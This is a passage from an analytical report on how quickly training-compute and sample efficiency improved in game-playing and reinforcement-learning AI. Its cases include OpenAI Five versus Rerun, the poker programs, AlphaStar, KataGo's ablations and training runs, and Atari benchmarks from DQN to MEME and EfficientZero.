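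That is a 5.1-fold gain, or between 4.6 and 5.7 given the stated errors. The real improvement may be larger, since Berner and colleagues report that Rerun was by then winning 98% of its games against the original. That is a lead of about 20 points on the TrueSkill scale, so Rerun must have drawn level earlier and with less compute.

The doubling time is much less certain. Hernandez and Brown use an interval of two months, which is simply how long Rerun took to train. OpenAI's summary of their work gives three months, which is the time from the championship match to the end of Rerun. The same 5.1-fold gain produces very different rates depending on the interval:

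| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun's training begins | Rerun's training ends | 55 | 23 days |
| Match against the champions | Rerun's training ends | 90 | 38 days |
| OpenAI Five's training begins | Rerun's training begins | 322 | 4.5 months |
| OpenAI Five's training begins | Rerun's training ends | 377 | 5 months |

There are good reasons to prefer the longer intervals. Little of the research that made Rerun efficient took place during its training, because the team was running finished code. According to Berner and colleagues, Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons from the original run, which led to the final code and environment. Comparing the same point in both projects, such as the start of training, gives 4.5 months.

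That rate is not exceptional. Hernandez and Brown also compare GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, with the Transformer and find a 9-fold efficiency gain in one year, or a doubling about every 4 months. Machine translation was a much older problem than Dota 2, but the neural networks that both translation systems used were new to the field.

Training OpenAI Five took a lot of computation, partly because the task and the network kept changing. Berner and colleagues list 15 major changes during training. In August 2018 they enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Later changes let the agent use more items, see more of the game's state or buy a dead hero back into play, and three introduced new versions of Dota 2. To avoid restarting training after each change, the team used a procedure it calls surgery, which adds new inputs or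 larger layers so that the altered network at first plays as well as the old one.

Hernandez and Brown caution that game patches, which they say arrived about every two weeks, account for some of the original system's extra computation, but they can't tell how much. Berner and colleagues give a similar frequency for surgeries of every kind, and most of the surgeries they list were the team's own improvements. Whether the changes came from patches or from the team, much of the computation went into learning versions of the task that the team later replaced.

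Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after each of some twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Surgery was therefore the faster option while the design was still changing, but it caused OpenAI Five to level off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

Batch size, the amount of game experience used in each update of the network, is a less obvious confounder. In small experiments on early training, a batch eight times larger let the agent reach the same skill in 2.5 times fewer updates, which saved time but used about 3.2 times as much computation. OpenAI Five's batches ranged from 1 to 3 million steps, while Rerun's held just under 1 million. Some of Rerun's saving may therefore come from smaller batches, which make training slower, rather than from new ideas. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches need less extra computation later in training,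 so this part of the gain is hard to estimate.

The 770 figure is also uncertain. It covers only the processors that updated the network, which made up about 30% of the run's cost. Another 30% went on processors that chose the agents' moves, 30% on running the games and 10% on overheads. The figure also omits any training before the last full restart. Berner and colleagues say it deserves "a large grain of salt", but they do not give the same warning about Rerun.

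These details favour the explanation that the first Dota run was wasteful, as long as "waste" includes the work of finding out what to build. They don't show how quickly a team could have found further savings once the design was settled.

### A series of two points

OpenAI published no third Dota system, and two systems are too few to show whether efficiency gains slowed or continued steadily. It stopped training the second, Rerun, after confirming that the final code could reproduce the original's performance. Rerun's rating was still rising, and the team had not yet moved settings such as the learning rate to their final values. Other developers of game-playing AI also moved on from very large runs, and Epoch AI found no game-playing models above 10²³ operations after 2021.

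OpenAI Five played with only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. Even if the work had continued, it might have shifted to the full game, which would have needed a new baseline.

Hernandez and Brown assigned Go and Dota to a different regime, but still compared the games' longer-run prospects with those of image recognition. The further gains they thought sufficient, 3-fold in Go and 5-fold in Dota over five years, seem to be derived from image recognition's 25-fold improvement between 2012 and 2018. Go's initial 8-fold gain times 3 is 24, and Dota's initial 5-fold gain times 5 is 25, in both cases over six years or less.

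Such gains would still amount to a severe fade. Efficiency would double every 38 months in Go and every 26 months in Dota, which is more than 9 times and about 30 times slower, respectively, than the published early rates. The comparison with image recognition also depends on whether AlphaZero, the first gain in Go, really saved computation. If it didn't, Go would have needed almost the whole 25-fold improvement in the next five years to match image recognition.

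### Poker, StarCraft II and Stratego

Developers in other games have also followed a first success that took a lot of compute with systems that needed much less, though in few of these pairs do both systems play equally well.

The largest reductions in computing are in poker. In January 2017 Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The project used well over 10 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) on a supercomputer, although that total covers more than the final training. Two and a half years later Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game. Its training took 12,400 core-hours, or about $150 of rented computing. The Libratus project used around 1,000 times as many core-hours, but the two programs played different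 games against different opponents.

Modicum, a two-player poker program that Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos built in 2018, offers a better comparison. It took about 700 core-hours to train and narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, a leading Carnegie Mellon program from 2016 that had taken about 2 million core-hours. This is an efficiency gain of nearly 3,000-fold in roughly two years, or a doubling about every two months.

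Part of the gain came from moving computation from training to play. Modicum searches ahead during a hand, so it needs only a cruder strategy prepared in advance. Training compute can therefore fall much faster than the total compute for training and play. This shift doesn't distort the Go comparison, because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both search during play.

The computing power used to train leading poker programs rose in 2020, when Brown and colleagues at Facebook presented ReBeL. It relied on far less knowledge of poker but went back to training on large numbers of graphics processors. As with AlphaZero, the developers accepted using more computing power to get a more general method. A chart of each year's leading poker program would show efficiency getting worse in 2020, even though the more efficient method was still available.

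In StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI processors, using roughly 2 × 10²³ operations in total, close to the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. In late 2020 a second team, at the Chinese company inspir.ai, presented StarCraft Commander, which beat grandmasters and professional players with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. A 10-fold gain in about 14 months means efficiency doubled about every 4 months. However, AlphaStar climbed a public ranking while StarCraft Commander played selected professionals, so the two programs may not have been equally strong. DeepMind's later StarCraft research turned to learning from recorded games, a separate problem with its own measure of success.

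The longest gap is in Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which pieces their opponent has placed where. DeepMind's DeepNash ranked among the top three players on a popular online platform in 2022. In late 2025 a different team, Samuel Sokota and colleagues, presented Ataraxos, which decisively beat one of the game's best human players. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, which the team contrasted with earlier budgets in the millions. If the cost fell about 1,000-fold in a little over three years, it halved about every four months. Cheaper computing accounts for some of that drop, but Ataraxos was also the stronger player, so training a system only as good as DeepNash would have cost even less.

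Stratego averages about the same rate of efficiency gain over three years as Go and Dota do over one, but this doesn't by itself show that the early gains lasted, because a single large saving can produce the same average. If most of DeepNash's training compute was unnecessary, a team could have eliminated it in 2023, and the doubling time would then have been weeks. The interval between two systems depends partly on when somebody decided to try again, which matters most for games, where few groups compete and the original team often loses interest after it succeeds.

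Researchers also have a reason to publish a second system when it uses much less compute than the first or is much stronger or more general, but little reason to publish one that reaches the same level with 90% of the compute. Hernandez and Brown likewise chose tasks with heavy investment and widely acknowledged progress. Because of this selection effect, domains where the second system saved little compute are likely to be missing from any list of pairs.

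### Gains before the first success

All of these comparisons begin with a system that already plays well, and Hernandez and Brown suspect that the fastest gains have often happened by then. Besides their guess about DQN, they offer an argument from brute-force search. A program that examined every possible continuation would play perfect Go, but no computer could finish the calculation. The methods behind AlphaGo reduced the computation from that starting point by an astronomically larger factor than any successor has achieved since. OpenAI's summary describes the required computation as going from "totally infeasible to merely high".

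The brute-force argument shows that the earlier gains were large, but not that they were fast. Programmers had about half a century to make them in Go, and Plaat notes that after years of stagnation, experts expected grandmaster-level play to take at least another decade. If there was a burst of progress before the first success, much of it must have come in the year or two after DeepMind applied deep reinforcement learning to the game. The arrival of a new method would explain that timing at least as well as a supply of easy gains would.

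The size of the earlier gains also depends on the baseline. The factor is astronomical against brute force and might be 1,000 against a scaled-up DQN, but nobody has calculated it against the best Go program of 2014. Hernandez and Brown accept that some of these numbers may not mean much. They recommend plotting each method's performance against training computation, which would let an analyst estimate how much more computation an older method would need to match a newer one. That works only if the older method keeps improving beyond the tested range. If it levels off below the newer method's performance, no amount of computation is enough and the efficiency gain has no finite value.

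If they are right about the timing, efficiency records begin after progress has started to slow and therefore understate the slowdown. A domain in which no system has yet succeeded could then be improving faster than any domain in their table, but it would have no efficiency figure.

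## Go from 2006 to 2026: ablations and a public training record

Records of Go programs cover a much longer period than the comparison of AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero. Enthusiasts rated Go programs for decades before AlphaGo, and the networks, training data and ratings of KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, are public. These records show how fast Go programs improved before deep reinforcement learning, what later reduced the compute needed for training, and how long large reductions continued.

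### Go programs before AlphaGo

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Stones are the unit of handicap in Go, where a weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Annual progress was uneven. In the Ing challenges, where the best program played strong teenagers for prize money, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but there was no progress in three other years.

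Grace attributes about half of the improvement to hardware, based on experiments in which doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. If better software contributed as much as better hardware, the efficiency of play doubled about as often as computer speed did, roughly every one and a half to two years. These programs did little or no training, so the gain was in how efficiently they chose moves.

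Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, was the big change of this period. A program using it played out many random games from a position and favoured the moves that won most often, rather than judging the position by hand-written rules. Yet the long-run rate of improvement hardly changed. Programs gained a little under a stone a year in the Ing challenges, which ended in 2000, and about a stone a year on an online Go server between 2007 and 2012. A short burst of progress around 2006 could still be hidden in the data, because ratings from before programs played online are poor, according to David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs.

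*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that progress with Monte Carlo tree search stalled below professional strength before AlphaGo. Grace's data show no stall up to 2013, so if there was one, it was brief.

Very few people were writing Go programs. Of the 14 programs whose developers Grace lists, individuals or pairs wrote nine and university groups wrote five. This supports Christiano's claim that investment in Go had been low before DeepMind arrived.

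According to Plaat, AlphaGo contained no single new technology. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with three neural networks, which DeepMind trained in four ways, partly on records of strong human games. The combination was new to Go, and a much larger team built it, so AlphaGo fits both the new-method and the burst-of-effort explanations.

### KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

After DeepMind published its method, other groups rebuilt it. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. Volunteers trained Leela Zero on their own machines over several years. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo to train with less computing power.

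*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo overtook ELF's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less computing than ELF's 74 GPU-years on the same GPU model. When both programs examined 1,600 positions per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games, a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo points.

GPU-years also depend on how well a team uses its hardware, so Wu made a second comparison based on the number of times each program's network evaluated a position during self-play:

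$$\text{cost} \propto \text{evaluations} \times b\,c^2$$

Here *b* is the number of network blocks, or groups of layers, and *c* is the number of channels, or values each layer stores for each point on the board. KataGo's network grew in stages from 6 blocks and 96 channels to 20 blocks and 256 channels, so its first evaluations each took about a 24th as much computation as its last. For ELF, Wu multiplied the average length of a game by 1,600 evaluations per move, then subtracted 20% for positions the search had already reached. This method also gave a factor of about 50.

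KataGo was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, but this figure is much rougher. Some of Leela Zero's training data had gone offline, so Wu interpolated the missing values. Leela Zero also learned partly from games played by ELF's networks, and Wu did not count the compute used to generate them. The ratings gave each program the same number of evaluations per move, which favoured Leela Zero's final network because it was twice as deep as KataGo's. These choices make Leela Zero look more efficient than it was. However, bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's training, which makes it look less efficient.

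Leela Zero and ELF followed the same published recipe, yet the two factors imply that one was about five times as efficient as the other. The biases may account for some of that difference, but the choice of baseline still matters a lot. AlphaZero's preprint appeared 18 months before KataGo's June 2019 run. A 50-fold gain over that period means efficiency doubled about every 3 months, while a 10-fold gain means it doubled about every 5 months.

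### What each technique contributed

Wu also ran ablations, repeating about two days of KataGo's training with one component removed each time. The last column of the table shows how many times more computation a run needed to reach the same rating without that component.

| Component removed | Rating after about 2 days | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomisation | 1242 | 1.37 |
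| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55 |

Playout cap randomisation addresses a conflict in training the network's two outputs. The network needs many finished games to learn to predict the winner, because each game supplies only one result. But it also needs careful searches to learn to predict good moves, and these increase the compute needed for each game. KataGo searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns, with a limit of 600 playouts (search steps that each add one position to the tree), later raised to 1,000. On the other turns it used 100 playouts, later 200, and did not record the search for training. That averages 225 to 400 playouts a move, compared with 1,600 for ELF.

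Self-play programs add random noise so that they sometimes consider unusual moves, but they may drop a good move too early if it looks bad at first. KataGo forced the search to give each unusual move a minimum number of playouts. If the move still looked poor, policy target pruning subtracted the forced playouts before training, so that the network didn't learn to copy them.

With global pooling, KataGo's network takes the average and maximum of some values over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. In each layer, AlphaZero's networks computed a point's values from nearby points, so information needed many layers to cross the board. Global pooling helps in Go because a fight in one corner can depend on threats in another.

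Two more techniques give the network more to predict. One has it predict the opponent's next reply, which could also work in many other tasks. The other is specific to Go and has it predict the final score and which player ends up owning each point. If a player loses because of a misjudged group of stones, the ownership of the points shows where the mistake was, while the result alone doesn't. KataGo also receives some hand-written information about the position, such as whether stones can be caught in a ladder, a common capturing sequence.

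The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The four techniques that Wu considers general contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two specific to Go contribute a factor of 2.6. AlphaZero's developers had deliberately excluded game-specific techniques, so part of KataGo's advantage comes from giving up AlphaZero's generality. Even the general techniques may not carry over to other games unchanged. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) argues that the best division of computation between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

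The ablations leave about 5.5-fold of the 50-fold reduction unexplained. Wu suspects that longer ablations would account for some of it, because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the two-day runs ended. Global pooling, for instance, made little difference early on. Wu attributes some of the rest to infrastructure and implementation. Slow use of the hardware can't be the main reason, though, because the reduction is 50-fold whether measured in evaluations or GPU-years.

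Wu's ablations leave out two choices that probably matter. He did not test the effect of starting with small networks, and the fixed playout limits he tested ranged from 100 to 600, far below ELF's 1,600. AlphaGo Zero also used 1,600, but AlphaZero had already halved that to 800, so some of the saving over ELF may come from searching less on each move.

### Waste, easy gains and three training runs

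In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says DeepMind kept AlphaZero plain to show that the method worked without extra optimisation. This left "low-hanging fruit that had specifically been left unpicked". In most research the majority of new ideas fail, but many worked just after AlphaZero, and the developers of Leela Chess Zero had the same experience.

This is good evidence that the early systems used far more computation than they needed. But the timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the wasteful-first-run explanation, in which most of the reduction comes with the second system. ELF and Leela Zero came after AlphaZero and still used a lot of computation, because their developers were trying to reproduce a result. The large reduction came only when someone made efficiency the goal.

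Removing waste also took ideas, many of them from other researchers. Facebook's earlier Go program Darkforest had learned to predict the opponent's reply, and image-recognition researchers had published a technique closely related to global pooling in 2018. Wu had also tested several of KataGo's techniques on records of professional games before he began self-play. The 1.4 GPU-years exclude all of this work, so the computation for the final run is a poor measure of how easy the gains were.

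If the gains were easy, they should have shrunk as Wu continued. KataGo's developers describe three private training runs, which allow a rough test. The first lasted seven days in February 2019, on up to 35 GPUs, and ended just above human level. The second, in May and June, passed that level after three and a half days on fewer GPUs, so it needed half the time and as little as a third of the GPU-days. The developers credit this to further improvements and much better hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). They estimate that the third run, which started in December 2019, learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the second.

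| Step | Time between starts | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's method to first run | 14 months | 17- to 25-fold | about 3 months |
| First run to second | 3 months | 2- to 3-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Second run to third | 7 months | 1.5- to 2-fold | 7 to 12 months |

The first row uses ELF's training compute as the figure for AlphaZero's method and divides the 50-fold reduction by the gain between the first two KataGo runs. On these figures, progress was at most half as fast by the end of 2019. This is the closest thing to a measured fade in Go, but it rests on three runs. With Leela Zero as the baseline, the first doubling time becomes 6 to 8 months, and the third step no longer looks clearly slower than the first.

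A slowdown at this point could come from fewer hours of work and too little computing power for experiments, even if plenty of easy gains remained. Wu says he could often do only one full run and left open questions such as the best network size. He mostly guessed how much weight to give KataGo's extra predictions, without careful tuning. He also worked on KataGo alongside a full-time job. He spent 30 or 40 hours a week on it during busy stretches of its early development, but now spends one or two in most weeks.

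### More training or better training

KataGo's third run ended in June 2020. The KataGo developers rated networks from the second and third runs against each other, which gives an unusually detailed record. The table shows the best network listed for each day of training.

| Day of training | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1146 | −1184 |
| 1.75 | −476 | −280 |
| 7.5 | 327 | 512 |
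| 15.5 | | 959 |
| 19 | 908 (end) | |
| 38.5 | | 1293 |
| 78 | | 1554 |
| 117 | | 1687 |
| 145.5 | | 1690 |
| 150 | | 1788 |
| 157 | | 1919 (end) |

KataGo's developers describe the third run as more than 700 Elo points stronger than the second. The final ratings differ by about 1,010 points, so the lower figure may date from before the last weeks of training. Either way, most of the gain came from more training. The third run used 28 GPUs at first and 46 later, for a total of about 18 GPU-years. That is about 13 times as much computation as the second run used, if the chips were equally fast. Around day 17, when the third run had used as many GPU-days as the whole second run, it was only about 80 points ahead.

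That comparison is a little unfair to the third run. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, towards the end of a run, and this can raise the network's rating sharply. The second run had received this boost by the time it finished, but the third had not by day 17. At the end of the third run, after four weeks with almost no improvement, the rating rose about 230 points in under two weeks, and the developers are sure that the lower learning rate was responsible. Anyone who saw the curve only up to day 145 could easily have concluded that KataGo had reached its limit.

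In November 2020, volunteers began a public run that continued from the third run's networks. By autumn 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, about 25 times as many as in the whole second run. Volunteers were still contributing about 400,000 games a week, slightly above the run's average, though only 62 people took part in the latest week recorded.

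The site rates these networks continuously, but at an equal number of search steps per move, which favours larger and slower networks. The developers estimate that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo points. They also caution that the ratings may be slightly inflated, since KataGo's networks play only one another. Some useful training barely affects the ratings. For example, Wu describes adding hand-picked positions to correct a blind spot about groups of stones that form a loop, a shape that seldom occurs in ordinary games. Rising ratings on the site therefore can't be converted directly into a gain in training efficiency.

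The dated changes to the project are easier to interpret, because many of them come with a comparison.

| Date | Change | Developers' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 60-block network for self-play | Larger than the 40-block network before it |
| March 2022 | Search that merges identical positions | 0 to nearly 100 Elo points, depending on hardware |
| January 2023 | New 18-block design | As strong as 60 blocks, but faster to run |
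| May 2024 | 28-block version | Stronger than the 18-block networks in equal time |
| March 2026 | New optimiser, mostly existing data | A strong network for general use |
| April 2026 | Larger 40-block network, extra data | Very strong |
| July 2026 | Transformer networks | Stronger and more efficient than all earlier models |

Only some of these are improvements in training. The new search lets the same network play better, as did an earlier update worth about 75 Elo points, according to KataGo's *Releases*. The 2023 design comes closer to a gain in training efficiency, because the developers report that it trains faster and learns more effectively, but they don't quantify the gain. The larger networks of 2024 and April 2026 combine a better design with more computation.

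Small networks give a rough measure of how quickly efficiency improved, at least for the compute used in play. By June 2020, KataGo's developers had a 10-block network nearly as strong as their best 15-block network of a year earlier. By Wu's formula, each evaluation took 3.4 times less compute, so efficiency doubled about every 7 months. In April 2025 an outside contributor known as lionffen posted a 6-block network that, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, may match or beat many of the old 10-block ones. That is another 6.7-fold reduction in compute over nearly five years, or a doubling of efficiency about every 21 months.

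The second doubling time is about three times as long as the first and close to the doubling time for software before AlphaGo. But when someone posts a small network depends on whether anyone wanted one, and good small networks learn from games played by larger ones. The comparison therefore describes a reduction in the compute needed to play, which may have required more training.

The March 2026 network is the best example of better training without more games. An outside researcher trained it mostly on KataGo's public data, using a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of examples. New self-play can't account for much of its strength. However, counting only the compute used in that final training would be misleading. In the 2019 run, self-play used up to 24 of 28 GPUs, while training the networks used one or two. A researcher who starts from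 existing games avoids by far the most compute-intensive step, which the volunteers have already done.

The transformers show how a method from outside Go can restart progress. KataGo added them nine years after researchers introduced the design for translation, and the volunteer run began using them for self-play in late summer 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, though AI Sensei sells that analysis. In September, KataGo's developers wrote that training problems were probably holding the new networks back and that fixing them should bring "free further improvements". This is much like the situation Wu described just after AlphaZero, with easy gains appearing soon after a new method arrived in an old domain.

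There appears to be no estimate of training compute after 2020 that is comparable to Wu's, so the size of these later gains is unknown. Compute is hard to estimate because volunteers use many kinds of hardware and each network inherits years of earlier games. Not all later research aims to reduce compute. For example, *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) uses nearly the same network as AlphaGo Zero and gives it very little information about each position.

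Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a few thousand dollars of rented computing is now enough to produce a strong Go program. KataGo's 2019 run took about 12,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $12,000 at a dollar an hour. Jang's lower cost could reflect better methods, cheaper chips or a lower standard of play.

Matches against people test KataGo's strength outside its own rating pool. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in July 2026. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol without a handicap ten years earlier. Measured against the best humans, Go programs may therefore have gained only about two stones in a decade, compared with one stone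 per year before 2013. Three games are a small sample, and professionals have improved by studying with these programs. Perfect play may also be only a few stones better than the best human play, in which case even a large gain in efficiency would add very little handicap.

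## Published learning curves in reinforcement learning

KataGo's records cover a single game. For Atari games and simulated robots, many research groups have published learning curves on the same tasks. A learning curve plots an agent's score against the number of steps it has taken. Dorner used these curves to measure sample efficiency up to August 2020, and later papers extend the Atari record to late 2026.

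### Reading efficiency off the curves

For each task, Dorner chose a score, noted how many steps each published agent needed to reach it, and fitted an exponential trend to the lowest step count known at each date. Papers that set no record also count as observations, so a long stretch without progress lengthens the estimated doubling time.

Atari agents play up to 57 games with only the screen as input. Researchers put the scores on a common scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is the average score of a professional games tester after about two hours' practice. This makes "human level" a modest standard, since the median human world record is 4,400%. Dorner took the median score across games and measured how quickly later agents matched four early ones: DQN, Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51.

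The robots are simulated and learn to walk, run or spin an object. The agent receives exact positions and joint angles in the state-based version of these tasks, and only images in the pixel-based version.

| Domain | Benchmark introduced | Combinations of task and score | Doubling times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 2013 | 4 | 10 to 18 months | 13 months |
| Robots, state-based | 2016 | 10 | 5 to 24 months | 11 months |
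| Robots, pixel-based | 2018 | 12 | 4 to 9 months | 5 months |

The youngest benchmark improved fastest, but Dorner gives three reasons for caution. The benchmark was less than three years old, so its trend covers a short period. Many of the pixel-based papers aimed specifically to improve sample efficiency, while most earlier work aimed for high final scores. One of Dorner's fitting methods also heavily weights a weak early agent, D4PG, which makes later progress look faster.

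Researchers already knew that agents learned from positions and joint angles in far fewer steps than from images. Several of the best pixel-based agents improved with a second objective that trained the network to summarise the image. Spillovers from the state-based tasks may therefore also explain part of the fast start on the pixel-based tasks.

Two robots, the walker and the cheetah, appear in similar form in both versions and can be compared more closely. For the walker, efficiency doubled every 11 to 15 months from state and about every 4 months from images. For the cheetah, it doubled every 7 to 9 months from state. From images, it doubled about every 4 months at the lowest score but every 8 or 9 months at the two higher scores, where efficiency therefore improved no faster on the younger benchmark.

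The appendix also gives doubling times for different scores. Agents usually reach high scores later than low ones, so if progress is fastest just after a level of skill comes within reach, efficiency should double faster for high scores. It does for all five state-based robots. For the one-legged hopper, the doubling time is 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000. But on Atari, efficiency doubles more slowly for high scores, taking 10 and 11 months for the two lower scores and 15 and 18 months for the two higher ones.

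These data give little support to the idea that a simple burst of effort explains the efficiency gains. The number of published results for robots rose in 2019, but Dorner saw no matching acceleration in efficiency. However, counting papers is a crude way to measure effort, which matters for later estimates of *r* that use Dorner's rates.

### Atari from 2015 to 2020

Researchers made quick gains on Atari in 2015 by correcting weaknesses in DQN. Double DQN, for example, reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Progress then stalled. C51 appeared more than a year and a half after Dueling DQN and needed only slightly fewer steps than the earlier agents to reach the same performance.

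C51 introduced a new idea. Earlier agents predicted the average future reward from each action, whereas C51 and other distributional methods predict the range of possible rewards and their probabilities. Other researchers soon refined this approach and combined it with older techniques, which produced a second burst of progress in 2017 and 2018. Dorner suggests that researchers had made most of the easy gains by the end of 2015 and that a breakthrough then made new ones possible. By mid-2018, researchers were already moving away from distributional methods in new agents.

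This sequence roughly fits the new-method explanation, but part of the second burst came from combining existing ideas. *Rainbow* (2017) combined distributional learning with five other improvements to DQN and matched DQN's best score after 7 million frames. DQN had trained on 200 million frames, which is 50 million steps because agents normally act once every four frames. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the most important components in Rainbow's ablations were prioritised replay, which repeats some past experiences more often than others, and multi-step learning, which counts several steps of actual reward before relying on a prediction. Prioritised replay dates from 2015 and multi-step learning from 1988.

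Dorner's appendix contains a small test of whether progress then faded. One of the fitting methods treats the best known efficiency as constant until someone sets a new record. This method requires choosing an end date, and Dorner tried two different ones.

| Score to match | Doubling time, series ending November 2019 | Doubling time, series ending August 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.4 months | 12.2 months | +17% |
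| Double DQN | 10.6 months | 12.8 months | +21% |
| Dueling DQN | 13.8 months | 17.0 months | +23% |
| C51 | 25.6 months | 42.6 months | +66% |

The second series adds almost nine months in which Dorner found no new record. Any such gap lengthens the estimated doubling time, so the table mostly shows how sensitive the estimates are to the end date. The gap itself is more informative, because the last record dates from 2018 and had therefore stood for at least 19 months by August 2020, long enough for almost two more doublings at the DQN rate.

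Even so, researchers may have made progress that does not appear in the data. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, scored 731% after 200 million frames in 2019, but Dorner could not obtain its learning curves. Researchers had also turned to other goals, such as beating the human benchmark in every game or learning from very little play.

The C51 row is unreliable. The record for matching C51's score changed only once in three years, and Dorner notes that a single misread or unusually lucky curve could account for that. The estimated doubling time ranges from 1.2 to 42.6 months, depending on the fitting method and end date.

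### Retuning Rainbow

In 2019 researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced a benchmark of 26 Atari games that limits an agent to 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each game. Their agent, SimPLe, learned to predict a game's next images and then trained on those predictions. It clearly beat Rainbow, which suggested that learning a model of the game was the way to learn from less data.

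Three months later, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, used Rainbow to match SimPLe's score after 70,000 steps. They changed three settings so that the agent updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, counted 20 steps of reward instead of 3 before relying on a prediction, and began learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. They did not tune the agent exhaustively.

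Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, went further and ran Rainbow with eight updates per step, 32 times the standard number. The retuned Rainbow and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games. SimPLe's largest reported advantage had been a tenfold saving in data on the game Freeway, but the retuned Rainbow scored 25 there against SimPLe's 16.7. Kielak concludes that SimPLe's apparent efficiency came from making more updates per sample, which its developers had not allowed Rainbow to do.

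Across the two studies, Dorner puts the improvement in Rainbow's sample efficiency at more than 10-fold when data are scarce. The gain required no new algorithm, so it could have come in 2017 if researchers had pursued it. A steep rise in 2019 on a chart of the best results would therefore reflect new attention to a neglected measure. Dorner warns that this kind of tuning probably has diminishing returns and that good settings, unlike insights, often fail to carry over to new tasks.

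Better sample efficiency also did not mean better training efficiency. If an agent reaches the same score in a tenth of the steps but makes 32 times as many updates per step, it makes about 3 times as many updates in total.

Increasing the number of updates per step stopped being an easy gain fairly soon. Kielak found that eight worked best for Rainbow. To go higher, later researchers had to counter a network's tendency to overfit its early experience, which they did by partly resetting the network at intervals. With resets, an agent called SR-SPR could use 16 updates per step. In this case, researchers did find the simplest change first and needed new ideas to go further.

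### Agent57 and MEME

While some groups worked with two hours of play, others raised the maximum training per game 450-fold in five years, from DQN's 200 million frames to 90 billion. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, criticises the design of leading agents for favouring final scores over learning efficiency, and notes that the largest runs contained about 50 years of play.

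*Agent57* (2020) reported the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. The agent needed 78 billion frames to do so, and its developers left data efficiency to future work. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues reached the same goal with 390 million frames in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (September 2022). Their agent, MEME, started from Agent57's design.

That is a 200-fold gain in 30 months, or a doubling every 4 months. But the total depends only on the last game each agent mastered. The gain in the median game was 35-fold, a doubling about every 6 months. In the least improved game it was 9-fold, a doubling every 9 or 10 months.

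MEME's gain required changes to the learning algorithm as well as new settings. Agent57 learned 32 styles of play, from cautious to exploratory, but each experience trained only the style that had produced it. MEME trains all of them on every experience. As a safeguard, agents commonly learn from predictions by an older copy of their network, but this slows the spread of new information. MEME instead ignores updates likely to push its network's predictions too far from the older copy's. In ablations by Kapturowski and colleagues, undoing this change hurt performance most. The added stability also let MEME reuse each experience more often than Agent57 did.

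The saving applies to reaching human level and may not extend to higher scores. MEME's median score was 1,185% after 1 billion frames, while Agent57's was 1,933% after 90 billion.

Atari was an established benchmark by 2020, but efficiency at the new goal of reaching human-level scores on all 57 games improved as fast as the published figure for Go. Agent57 fits the description of an inefficient first run. The series ends with MEME, so it doesn't show whether the gains continued.

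### The 100,000-step benchmark since 2019

The two-hour benchmark has a much longer series of results. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, the first agent to exceed the human benchmark's average under this limit. Its median score was 109%, compared with 14% for SimPLe 32 months earlier.

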